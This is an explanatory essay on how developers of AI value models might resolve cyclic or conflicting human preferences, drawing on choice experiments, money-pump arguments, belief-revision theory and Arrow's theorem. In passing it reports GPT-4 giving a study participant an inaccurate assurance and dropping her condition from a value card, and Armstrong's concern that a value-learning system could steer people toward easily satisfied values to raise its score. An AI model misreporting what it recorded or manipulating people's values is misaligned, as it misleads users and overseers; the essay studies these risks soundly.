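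An online follow-up with 500 people gives less reason for confidence. It used only the independence rule, under which mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit its reversed version at the same rate. With rules this complicated, a revision is weak evidence of what people endorse.

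In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original experiment and ran a new one with 451 people. They concluded that people treat violations of only two of the six rules as mistakes. The first is transitivity, and the second is that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Because the new experiment focused on the second rule, the evidence that people treat transitivity violations as mistakes still comes largely from the 41 violations in the original experiment.

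A third study, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested four rules, including transitivity, and counted a violation as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. Roughly 70% of the violations that could be clearly classified were intentional, and intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity too. However, the researchers deliberately chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. The two sets of results are compatible if people correct careless cycles and keep those they have reasons for.

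All these experiments used lotteries or investments. Choosing between a frank medical answer and a kind one may differ, because people can have moral reasons for each comparison and the better answer may depend on the patient.

### How the question steers the answer

A person who is shown that her choices are inconsistent may think the researchers want her to fix them. To measure this, Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the pairs that conflicted, so an invitation to revise has little effect by itself. But the researchers also pointed out the mismatch in the conflicting pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate students who changed their minds from those who just felt they should look consistent. Benjamin and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by always letting students keep their choices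 or change both.

Herweg and colleagues argue that the check itself may have introduced a bias, by making the sensible rules look better next to absurd reversed ones than they would have alone. In their own study, they left out the reversed rules, called the sensible ones "choice assistants" and let everyone revise their choices, including people who had broken no rule. They also cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who gave people arguments against their specific choices and found that many kept those choices.

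AI interviewers add another source of influence. GPT‑4 wrote the moral graph's stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope to replace the stories with real ones from users' conversations. One way to test the effect would be to write each story in both directions. If one group agrees that moving from discipline to curiosity is wiser, and a different group agrees that moving from curiosity to discipline is wiser, the stories are producing the agreement.

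One published interview shows that an AI system can also lose part of an answer. A Christian participant's card told the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected because she would not encourage anyone to follow another religion. GPT‑4 assured her that the card wouldn't guide the chatbot's conversations with all users, although the study was collecting values for a shared model. She then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". GPT‑4 thanked her for submitting her value, but the card shown in the transcript doesn't include her condition.

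Armstrong identifies a more serious risk in systems that learn someone's values while also trying to satisfy them. Such a system could score higher by asking questions that lead people towards values that are easy to satisfy. He thinks designers can remove this incentive, and his limits on hypotheticals also give the system fewer chances to steer people. A simpler precaution is to keep the program that asks the questions separate from the one that earns a reward for the answers.

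Developers could combine several of these safeguards for the medical chatbot. They could show a judge all three answers in random order and let her change any comparison, call the answers equal, decline to rank them or keep the cycle. They could mix in sets of answers she had already ranked consistently, to see how often she changes those, and ask again some weeks later with different wording. If she gives up C≻A both times, they have a good reason to remove it. If she gives up C≻A the first time and B≻C the second, they still don't know whether the patient should get A or C.

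## Is a cycle a mistake?

Asking a judge to resolve a cycle assumes that something is wrong with it. Perhaps she made a mistake in one comparison, or had to choose between two answers when she had no preference. In either case, the record of her values is wrong, and better measurement would correct it. But she may really hold all three preferences in the cycle. Some philosophers think that would make her irrational, while others see no error to correct.

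### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a new professor and a corrupt dean, who has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. She already has A, and the dean offers her C in exchange for A and a bribe of $20. Then he offers B for C and another $20, and finally A for B and another $20. She prefers each new contract to the one she gives up, so she pays every time. She ends up with A again and is $60 poorer.

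The argument is fair only if the dean knows no more than she does, since a swindler with secret information can cheat anyone. Suppose, then, that she knows all three offers in advance and works backwards. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A at a cost of $60. She prefers C at a cost of $20, so she would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between A and C, and she pays $20 once for C, which she prefers.

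Foresight does not protect her from every sequence of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, have the exploiter ask for money first. In the dean's version, she again has A, and the talks end as soon as she accepts one of these offers:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no cost.
3. Swap A for C at no cost.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. If she refuses the second offer, she will therefore end up with C, so she would accept it and take B. The first offer is then a choice between paying $20 for A and ending up with B, and we can assume she would rather pay. So she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

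An older pump, from Rabinowicz's *Money pump with foresight* (2000), also works on people who plan ahead, by repeating any offer they refuse. But it assumes that someone who has just chosen irrationally would still trust herself to choose rationally afterwards. The newer pump avoids this assumption because each predicted choice ends the talks. If a difference of one cent never changes her preferences between contracts, the dean could collect over a million dollars with his first offer. He would need about 100 million more offers in reserve but would never have to make them.

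### Refusing to trade

The professor could also decide beforehand to keep A and refuse every offer. This would protect her, but at the third offer she would be turning down C, which she prefers, for the sake of an old plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available. On that assumption, the plan gives her no reason to refuse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees in an essay on why people who don't believe in moral truth should still do ethics, because he doesn't think it is irrational to keep a commitment that conflicts with one's later preferences. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong forum post, calls the assumptions behind these arguments very unrealistic, though its writer isn't defending cyclic preferences.

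Sticking to a plan may be easier for software than for people, since a developer could program a system never to pay for an option it has already given up. But a plan covers only the options that someone foresees. In Carlsmith's example, a person chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla, learns that strawberry is also available, and then pays to switch to vanilla. Her switch looks foolish even though no one has tricked her.

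Some cycles disappear when we describe the options more fully. Carlsmith imagines someone who would rather have a moderately happy child than none, and would rather have none than a very happy child who needs an expensive operation. But if she had the moderately happy child and the operation were available, she would feel obliged to pay for it. The cycle disappears if we treat having a child and refusing the operation as a different outcome from having a child for whom no operation exists. *Money-Pump Arguments* allows such distinctions only where it can be rational to care about them, because otherwise people could explain away any cycle. In a value model, a cycle could mean that the developers left out something the judge cared about.

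### Which preference should she drop?

Even if the money pump shows that the professor should change, it doesn't show how. If she keeps A, she acts against her preference for C over A. If she stops at C, she acts against her preference for B over C, and if she stops at B, against her preference for A over B. Any of these choices would keep her from paying to end up where she started. Carlsmith concludes that becoming consistent means giving up something that part of her cares about, and she may care about all of these preferences more than about the money.

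The threat of a loss doesn't show which preference to drop, which is a serious limit for anyone revising a value model. In the three-answer example, it gives no more reason to drop C≻A, which had 55 of 100 judgements, than to drop A≻B, which had 80. The threat also matters less for a chatbot that gives a patient one answer than for an AI agent that makes a long series of trades.

Writers on AI forums have tried to give agents a more practical reason to become consistent. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts compares an inconsistent agent to a company that keeps changing between three chief executives with different priorities. The company might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, which wastes effort even if no one exploits it. *Agency and Coherence* adds that consistent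 agents, once they exist, will deliberately exploit inconsistent ones. Both arguments suggest that consistent agents will tend to do better. But the company could stop the waste by keeping any one of the executives, and competition might reward the one who is best at making money, whatever the company originally valued.

Carlsmith is more persuaded by a kind of argument for transitivity that doesn't depend on losing money. In one example, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can choose a lottery with equal chances of an apple or a pear, or one with equal chances of an orange or grapes. The first seems better, because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But the second also seems better, because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. She has to give up either the cycle or this natural way of comparing lotteries. Like the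 money pump, the argument doesn't show which of her four preferences she should give up.

### Tversky's lotteries

It is hard to establish whether real people have such preferences, because they often give different answers to the same question. In the classic experiment, from 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky used five lotteries in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a later version with updated prizes, the first lottery gave a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00. Each lottery after that added 1 in 24 to the chance and took $1.40 off the prize, so the fifth gave an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40.

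Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring lotteries and pick the bigger prize. Between the first and fifth lotteries, the difference in odds would be too large to ignore, so they would pick the fifth, completing a cycle. He tested 18 students, kept the eight whose first answers fitted this pattern, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair. By his own test, the majority choices of five of the eight contained cycles that chance could not explain. According to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), his statistics were faulty, and current methods find three such students.

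Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to counting majorities at all. They imagine an adviser who meets her student three times a week at one of three places on campus. She teaches in a different building each day and always prefers the place nearest to where she has just taught. Over the term, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she has a consistent ranking every day, which is Condorcet's paradox within one person.

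They propose a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) − P(A≻C) ≤ 1

Suppose someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Both must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, a consistent person also ranks A above C. If she picks A over C only 70% of the time, which is below that minimum, switching between consistent rankings can't explain her choices. Yet her majority choices still form a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C. The majority test can therefore miss real inconsistency, as well as report it where there is none.

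The three-answer example passes the triangle test, because 0.80 + 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.95, which is less than 1. One person whose ranking changed between judgements, but was consistent each time, could have given all 300 judgements. She could not have done so if C had beaten A by more than 60 to 40.

Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students failed the test by more than chance would explain. They repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they hadn't preselected, using three sets of lotteries. One student failed on two sets, and nobody else failed on any. Across the 54 tests, chance alone would produce about three failures.

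But the same totals can hide very different behaviour, as Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, pointed out in reply. The three-answer totals, for instance, could also come from one judge who compared all three pairs on each of 100 days, as follows:

| Her answers that day | Days |
|---|---|
| A≻B, B≻C, C≻A | 55 |
| B≻A, C≻B, A≻C | 20 |
| Ranking A, C, B | 20 |
| Ranking A, B, C | 5 |

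Her answers form a cycle on 75 days out of 100, yet she passes the triangle test. Passing shows only that consistent rankings could explain the totals.

The most recent analysis gives more support to real cycles. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four repetitions of his experiment. In the three studies that didn't preselect participants, a model that violates the triangle inequality best described 20 of 77 people. The proportion varied widely, from one of 18 people in Regenwetter and colleagues' study to 11 of 30 in another. Ranyard and colleagues could also predict who would have majority cycles. Of 29 people whose other choices suggested a cycle, 20 had one in the main data, compared with five of the 31 others. Random slips would not be so predictable, although a habit of switching between rankings might be.

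For most of the people with cycles, the best model was one in which they weigh the difference in odds against the difference in prizes, instead of judging each lottery separately. A large difference can then count for more than the small differences that add up to it. If this happens because people overlook small differences in odds, the four choices between neighbouring lotteries are more likely to be mistakes, and the choice of the fifth over the first would be sound. That suggests revising the four choices. A minimal-change rule would instead reverse the choice of the fifth over the first, because that single change breaks the cycle.

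### When priorities shift between sessions

Lotteries have few moral stakes, but people's moral choices can vary too. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed around 6–20% of their answers to repeated questions within two weeks. The study didn't count cycles.

Each session had 60 comparisons. The patients differed in up to eight features, including their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The layout of the six repeated comparisons changed each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all the changes in people's answers, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check. People who took longer to answer or considered more features were also slightly less consistent.

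To see whether people's priorities had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. The models differed slightly more when the sessions were further apart. Some people changed much more than others, which made their choices harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate that was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. A version of the language model GPT‑2 trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only five points, but it was less accurate for every group. For the least stable people, a model trained on one session generally became less accurate as time passed.

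The more stable people tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. A developer should trust their early answers if the cause was fatigue and their later answers if it was reflection, but the choices alone don't show which it was. Pooling sessions in which a person's priorities differed can produce a cycle that the person never held at any one time, as with the adviser's meeting places.

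### Choosing without a preference

Most of these experiments, like most preference datasets, make people choose one of two options. If someone has a gap in her preferences, a forced choice records a preference she doesn't have, and a few such choices can produce a cycle.

Suppose a judge can't rank a frank answer against a kind one. The developers then correct a small error in the frank answer. She prefers the corrected version to the original, but the correction is too small for her to rank either version against the kind answer. If she is forced to choose, she might pick the original frank answer over the kind one, and later the kind one over the corrected version. Together with her real preference for the correction, these choices form a cycle. If she tosses a coin for the two comparisons she can't make, this happens a quarter of the time. The right repair is to delete both forced choices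 and leave those pairs unranked. A rule that deletes only one of them restores consistency but leaves a made-up preference in the model.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that such gaps are common because people's values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. Reward functions wrongly represent people as able to compare everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that can leave options unranked, such as partial orders or scores that are ranges instead of single numbers. They would use ordinary reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values.

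The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that some of these options are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of slightly better sculptors that ends with Michelangelo, and it seems unlikely that any one small improvement would make the sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither seems more creative and a slight improvement to one would not make him more creative than the other. John Broome and others reply that "more creative" may just be vague. One of them may also be more creative without our being able to tell. A forced choice between the two would look the same on all these views.

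The three-answer example has a similar pattern, with a clear majority for A over B and closer results when C is compared with either. Perhaps many judges thought A was better than B but couldn't rank C against either. However, random choices between B and C would rarely give B a majority as large as 60 to 40. If there is a gap between A and C, the chatbot can give either of them but not B, because A is better than B.

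There is also a money pump for gaps in preferences. Someone who can't rank the kind answer against either frank one might swap the corrected frank answer for the kind one, then the kind one for the original frank answer, which is worse than the one she started with. She can avoid this loss by remembering what she gave up, but that again means letting her past choices limit her present ones. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends complete preferences with its own money pump, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires complete, globally consistent preferences.

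### Finding the cause

A developer can learn more by having the same judge compare all three pairs twice in one sitting, with other questions in between. Birnbaum uses the repeated questions to estimate how often people slip. If a judge reverses 18% of her answers within a sitting, her error rate is about 10%, assuming that her preferences stay fixed during the sitting and her slips are independent. At that rate, someone with a consistent ranking would give the same cycle twice in under 1% of sittings, while someone who really held the cyclic preferences would do so in about 53%. But if she remembers her first answers and repeats them, the estimate of her error rate will be too low.

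An option to answer "no preference" would reveal many of the gaps, and asking for reasons would help with the rest:

| Cause of the cycle | Same pairs again in one sitting | "No preference" allowed | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The cycle rarely returns | She still ranks every pair | One answer doesn't fit her reasons |
| Changing priorities | Each sitting is consistent | She ranks every pair | They differ between sittings |
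| Gaps | Some answers flip at random | She uses it for those pairs | She sees merits on both sides |
| Cyclic preferences | The same cycle returns | She keeps all three preferences | Each pair has its own reason |

People may invent reasons afterwards, so the last column is the weakest evidence.

Repeating the questions cannot show whether a stable cycle is a mistake, because the judge holds the same preferences either way. When experiments showed people their own inconsistent choices, some people changed them and others kept them. If the judge understands the cycle and still stands by it, the model of her values should include it as an accurate record of what she prefers. Defenders of the money-pump argument would still call her irrational, but they could not tell the developers which comparison to change.

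The medical chatbot's developers have only totals for each pair, so they can't run any of these checks on their existing data. Having 100 judges compare every pair twice would take 600 new judgements, twice as many as they have now.

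## What decides which comparison gives way

Even when everyone agrees that a cycle is a mistake, someone has to choose which of its comparisons to give up. The methods described so far make that choice in different ways, and for the three-answer example they produce four different results:

| Method | Result | Majorities reversed | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | A, B, C | C≻A | The verdict with the fewest judgements is the least entrenched |
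| Kemeny | A, B, C | C≻A | Every judgement counts the same, whichever pair it concerns |
| Bradley–Terry | A, C, B | B≻C and C≻A | Each answer has a single level of quality, which affects all its comparisons |
| HodgeRank | A, C, B | B≻C and C≻A | The same, with strength of preference measured in log odds |
| Revision by C≻A | C, A, B | B≻C | C≻A is authoritative, so nobody weighs it against the other verdicts |
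| Nash equilibrium | C two thirds of the time, otherwise A or B | None | A policy should at least draw with every rival |

Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank rank B below C because the judges preferred A to B by a wide margin, 80 to 20. Kemeny's method doesn't use that result when ordering B and C. None of the methods ranks B first. Ranking B first would require a reason to distrust the 80 to 20 result, which is the judges' clearest preference.

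### Where a ranking could come from

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates the problem with a database containing four beliefs: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Giving up any one of the four beliefs restores consistency, and logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. Yet hardly anyone would give up the belief that Sweden is in Europe, so people must also be ranking the beliefs in some way.

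The easiest way to rank comparisons is by the number of judgements that support them. This works well when the judgements are independent attempts to answer the same question, because a 55 to 45 result is more likely to be luck than an 80 to 20 result. But a count can't distinguish a widely shared value from a prejudice that is just as common. Suppose 90 of 100 judges prefer medical advice signed by a man to the same advice signed by a woman, while the developers' guidelines include a rule that a doctor's sex shouldn't matter. If the rule counts as one judgement, the judges' preference will rank above it.

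Doyle and Wellman (1991) give a real example of this kind in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*. In redlining, lenders refuse loans to everyone in neighbourhoods they consider bad risks. Statistics may support the practice, but the law often forbids it, because it can discriminate against ethnic groups and keep a neighbourhood poor.

Like Bradley–Terry scores, counts depend on how many judgements the developers chose to collect on each pair. Asking judges how confident they are would avoid this problem, but prejudiced people may be the most confident.

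Gärdenfors bases entrenchment on how important a belief is for planning, science or reasoning in general. The nearest equivalent in a value model might be a preference that explains many others. If a judge's preference for accuracy explains 40 of her comparisons, and she once picks an inaccurate answer, it makes sense to give up that one comparison. But a prejudice can also explain many comparisons. If she marks down nearly every answer from a doctor with a foreign name, the one time she judged such an answer fairly will look like the mistake.

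Generality could also decide which comparison gives way. A principle such as "don't deceive patients" should normally outrank one odd verdict. In the swan example, however, the general claim should probably give way, because it only summarised the swans people had seen so far. Research on default reasoning, in which programs draw conclusions that usually hold, often does the opposite and lets a specific rule override a general one. For example, most patients may want a full explanation, but if patients in severe pain want a short one, the specific rule should apply to them.

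Sometimes neither rule is more specific. In a well-known example that Doyle and Wellman discuss, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A more specific rule may also have less evidence behind it. Doyle and Wellman give the example of a forecast for the Mets, a baseball team. There are statistics for home games, for games with a certain pitcher and for games with a certain batter, but perhaps only a handful of games meet all three conditions. The same problem arises if a value model contains thousands of judgements about medical answers in general and only five about answers for people with this patient's illness.

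The person could instead rank her own preferences. Haret and Wallner take this idea from Amartya Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, in which he suggested using rankings of preferences to understand conflicts among them. Suppose a judge prefers C to A because C is more reassuring, but based her other two comparisons on accuracy. If she thinks accuracy should come first in medical advice, she has a reason of her own to give up C≻A.

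The person's own ranking of which comparisons she would rather keep is the only one of these rankings that gives her any authority over the result, but she may rank a prejudice highly too. Her ranking can also contain a cycle. If she would rather keep A≻B than B≻C, B≻C than C≻A, and C≻A than A≻B, she needs another ranking to repair the first.

### Revision as a choice

Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, argues that the usual reason for keeping old beliefs is economic. Beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire, so discarding them unnecessarily is wasteful. He therefore treats revision as an ordinary choice. To give up a belief, a person considers every set of beliefs she could be left with, including sets that drop more beliefs than necessary. She ranks the sets by preference and picks one that no other set ranks above.

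This changes what happens in a tie. AGM theory keeps only what the tied options have in common, which may be worse than any of them. Doyle and Wellman illustrate the danger with a hungry donkey that can eat nearby hay or more distant apples. It prefers closer food but also prefers apples to hay, and it will starve if it refuses to decide. The chatbot's developers are in a similar position if they treat B≻C and C≻A as equally entrenched, which leaves A and C unranked. On Doyle's account, they may pick one of the tied repairs.

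Picking one of the conflicting comparisons isn't always wise, though. When two fighting children each say the other started it, a parent shouldn't just believe one of them.

Doyle's approach also lets people give up beliefs that don't conflict with any others. He proves that his kind of contraction can violate the vacuity postulate, which says that removing a belief someone doesn't hold should change nothing. This is useful for value models because ordinary repairs only remove comparisons that take part in a conflict, so they leave in place a prejudice that fits with all the person's other preferences. Doyle's approach allows her to drop the prejudice if she would rather not have it.

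But the same freedom permits wishful thinking. Doyle points out that people find some facts very painful to know, such as a spouse's infidelity. The developers of a medical chatbot might similarly prefer a model that omits the awkward fact that the truth will distress a patient. Preferring to hold a belief is no evidence that it is true, so the approach seems safer for values than for facts.

### When the criteria disagree

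Doyle notes that someone might keep one belief rather than another because it is more specific, more recent, longer held, more probable or backed by a higher authority. Each criterion covers only some cases, and the criteria can conflict. A universal method would have to combine them into one ranking of the possible revisions, much as an election combines many people's votes into one ranking of the candidates.

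Elections have a familiar problem. In the three-answer example, suppose the developers use three criteria to decide which comparison to give up, and the criteria give these invented rankings:

| Criterion | Give up first | Give up second | Give up last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | C≻A | B≻C | A≻B |
| Expertise of the judges | A≻B | C≻A | B≻C |
| The person's own ranking | B≻C | A≻B | C≻A |

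Two of the three criteria favor giving up C≻A before B≻C, two favor giving up B≻C before A≻B, and two favor giving up A≻B before C≻A. These majority rankings form a cycle, as the original comparisons do, so no revision is best. Under Doyle's definition, the beliefs then stay as they were.

Other ways of voting have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes Condorcet's paradox as one sign of this wider difficulty. Doyle and Wellman extended the theorem to criteria that leave some options unranked, and Doyle applied their version to belief revision. It has five conditions:

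| Condition | In plain words | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective rationality | The method accepts any set of criteria and produces a transitive ranking | It works only for some criteria, or its ranking contains cycles |
| Pareto principle | If one criterion prefers X to Y and none prefers Y to X, so does the method | The method overrides a preference that no criterion opposes |
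| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two | Withdrawing a third option reverses the order |
| No dictator | No single criterion always gets its way | One criterion overrules all the others together |
| Conflict resolution | If any criterion compares X and Y, so does the method | Some conflicts stay unresolved |

No method meets all five conditions when there are more than two possible revisions. Even the smallest cycle of preferences has three possible revisions, one for each comparison that could be dropped.

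Doyle concluded that a universal method of rational revision is unlikely to exist. In an earlier draft, *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1990), he had written that none exists. The weaker conclusion is easier to defend because developers can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its assumptions.

The simplest way is to rank the criteria and accept the first as a dictator. The second criterion then decides only where the first ranks two options equally, and so on down the list. Doyle and Wellman compare this to a hierarchy of courts, in which the highest court to hear a case settles it. The drawback is that a higher criterion always overrides the lower ones, no matter how many of them oppose it.

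Giving up the least entrenched belief in each conflict has a similar weakness. Doyle imagines 1,001 beliefs of almost equal value, where the most valuable one conflicts with each of the others. A strict ranking keeps that one belief and discards the other 1,000. In a value model, consolidation would likewise keep a principle and discard 1,000 verdicts that conflict with it, even if the principle were only slightly more entrenched than each verdict.

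Developers could instead divide authority between the criteria, so that doctors' judgements settle questions of accuracy and patients' judgements settle questions of tone. A theorem by Sen shows that this can conflict with the Pareto principle that unanimous preferences should be respected. Suppose the doctors have authority over revisions 1 and 2 and prefer 1, while the patients have authority over 3 and 4 and prefer 3. If both groups also prefer 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, respecting all these preferences produces the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4, 1.

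Doyle also suggests limiting the kinds of criteria the method must handle. This would work if the remaining criteria never conflicted in the troublesome ways, but Doyle and Wellman prove that even ordinary default rules can produce every strict ranking of three options.

Giving up independence may be easier to accept. Greaves and Lederman recommend it in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) for the related problem of combining the preferences that some philosophers use to compare different people's well-being. Kemeny's method violates independence, since withdrawing B changes the best answer from A to C. Doyle warns that such methods can behave erratically because irrelevant information may change the result.

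The theorem also assumes that criteria only rank the revisions. If each criterion gave every revision a score on a common scale, developers could add up the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they trusted most. Doyle and Wellman doubt that people can supply such precise numbers. Armstrong's synthesis of one person's preferences also needs such numbers, and he leaves open how to set the common scale.

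The theorem is less of an obstacle for a developer with a few known criteria, because she only needs a method that combines those criteria acceptably, not one that can combine every possible set. But where the criteria conflict, her weights or order of priority will determine the result, so she can't claim that consistency requires it.

### Three meanings of the smallest change

Making the smallest possible change may not avoid the need for a ranking, because "smallest" can mean different things. Alechina and colleagues count how many comparisons a change removes. AGM remainders require only that no comparison is removed needlessly, meaning that putting any of them back would restore the conflict. Kemeny's method measures distance in votes.

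These can give opposite results. Suppose the developers add a fourth answer, D, and people judge it exactly as they judged C, so that B beats D by 60 to 40 and D beats A by 55 to 45. Nobody compares C with D. There are now two cycles, and A≻B belongs to both.

| Meaning of "smallest" | Comparisons given up | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest removals | A≻B | B |
| Shortest distance in votes | C≻A and D≻A | A |
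| No needless removal | Either of the above, or one of three other pairs | Could be any of the four |

Removing A≻B breaks both cycles, but it discards the clearest verdict, which had a majority of 60 votes, and puts A last. Reversing C≻A and D≻A changes two comparisons, but each had a majority of only ten votes. The rule against needless removals still allows any of the four answers to come out best.

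The first two measures give a definite result only because each assumes a ranking of how entrenched the comparisons are. Counting removals treats all comparisons as equally entrenched, and counting votes treats those with larger majorities as more entrenched.

Rott considers a rule that a revision should lose as few true beliefs as possible. He proves that a revision which follows this rule and contradicts an old belief must take a side on every question, including those on which the person had no opinion. He notes that the philosopher W. V. Quine also valued simplicity, generality and precision in a theory. These qualities depend only on the new beliefs, not on how much they differ from the old ones, and Rott thinks belief revision theory has neglected them.

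### The same preferences on a different list

The smallest change also depends on how developers write the preferences down, even when the different lists have the same consequences. For example, suppose a model ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and its developers must now accept D≻A. They could have stored the old ranking as a short list of the three comparisons between neighbours, A≻B, B≻C and C≻D, or as a full list of all six comparisons. Transitivity makes the two lists equivalent, but they give different counts of what each new ranking removes:

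| New ranking | Removed from the short list | Removed from the full list |
|---|---|---|
| D, A, B, C | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, D, A | 1 | 3 |
| C, D, A, B | 1 | 4 |
| B, D, A, C | 2 | 3 |

If B≻C has the least support, developers using the short list will remove it and get the ranking C, D, A, B. With the full list, that ranking requires more removals than any of the other three, so a rule of fewest removals excludes it. The full list also permits B, D, A, C, which the short list excludes.

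Developers could also store the whole ranking as one entry, perhaps because the judges ranked all four answers on a single form. D≻A contradicts that entry, so a method that removes whole entries would leave only D≻A. Doyle describes a similar problem with a method by the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel, which sometimes replaces all the sentences in a base with a single new one. The next contraction may then discard that sentence, along with everything left of the original base.

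A sensible precaution is to store which comparisons the judges actually made. If they compared only neighbouring answers, such as A with B and B with C, nobody directly judged A against C, so losing A≻C shouldn't count as a further loss. But a judge who ranks four answers in one go doesn't make separate comparisons, and her ranking alone doesn't show whether developers should list only the three between neighbours or all six possible pairs. Developers could also record why people hold each preference. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* argues that revising beliefs by their recorded reasons seems to take no more computation than revising them by entrenchment.

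## Should new judgements override old ones?

AGM revision always accepts the new input and changes older commitments to fit it. In a value model, the latest judgement would therefore override earlier ones even if the annotator was tired, misread the question or wanted to mislead the developers. Sincere judgements can be unreliable too, since people sometimes change their answers when they see the same pair of options again.

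This requirement, known as the success postulate, is the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person may reasonably find some claims so implausible that nothing could make her believe them. Non-prioritized revision methods can reject new input or accept only part of it. Logicians devised these methods for beliefs, so the application to a value model below is an illustration and not a published result.

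### One judgement against a principle

Suppose the medical chatbot's value model contains a long-held principle, P, and a fact from one patient's notes, F:

- P: never tell a patient anything false.
- F: this patient will not recover.

A new annotator then judges that the best reply to this patient leaves out the survival figures and tells her she will recover (N). Any two of P, F and N are consistent, but all three together are not.

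Standard revision accepts the new judgement N, so it must drop either P, the ban on false statements, or F. If the developers protect F because it is a fact, one annotator's judgement removes the ban for every patient.

Semi-revision gives N no special status. It adds N to the belief base and then consolidates, which removes the least entrenched of the three. If thousands of judgements support P, it will probably remove N. If the developers rank judgements by expertise and N came from a senior doctor, it might remove P instead. Like consolidation, semi-revision works on a belief base but not on a belief set.

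Screened revision, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, protects a core of commitments. It adds an input to the model only if the input is consistent with the core, and it never removes anything from the core. But protecting only P would give the wrong result here. N is consistent with P, since telling the patient that she will recover would be fine if it were true. The revision would therefore add N, keep P and remove F, and the revised model would imply that she will recover. To block N, the developers would have to protect the facts in her notes as well as their principles.

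Credibility-limited revision starts with a set of credible sentences. If N is in the set, the model revises in the standard way and may lose P. Otherwise, the model doesn't change. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* adds a middle level, at which the model drops any belief that the input is false but doesn't accept the input.

That 2023 paper and *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) both sort inputs into three classes in this way. The middle level would be a poor compromise here, because the model would lose P or F without gaining a new judgement. P and F together imply that N is wrong, so the model can't stop rejecting N while it contains both.

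Selective revision accepts part of an input. A transformation function f replaces the input with something weaker that follows from it, and the model revises by that:

K∘N = K∗f(N)

If f(N) is "leave out the survival figures", it is consistent with both P and F, so the model gains information without losing any. This seems the best result of the five, but someone has to decide which part of each judgement to accept. One part may also depend on another. Perhaps the annotator wanted to omit the figures only because they would contradict the reassurance.

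Which part of a new judgement to accept can depend on the facts. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) describes a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can still move it but not fill it. Their method therefore weakens the instruction separately for each way the world might be. They designed it for changes in the world, but the idea also applies here. If the developers didn't know whether the patient would recover, the model could accept all of N for the case where she does, and only the advice about the figures for the case where she doesn't.

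### Claims that need an explanation

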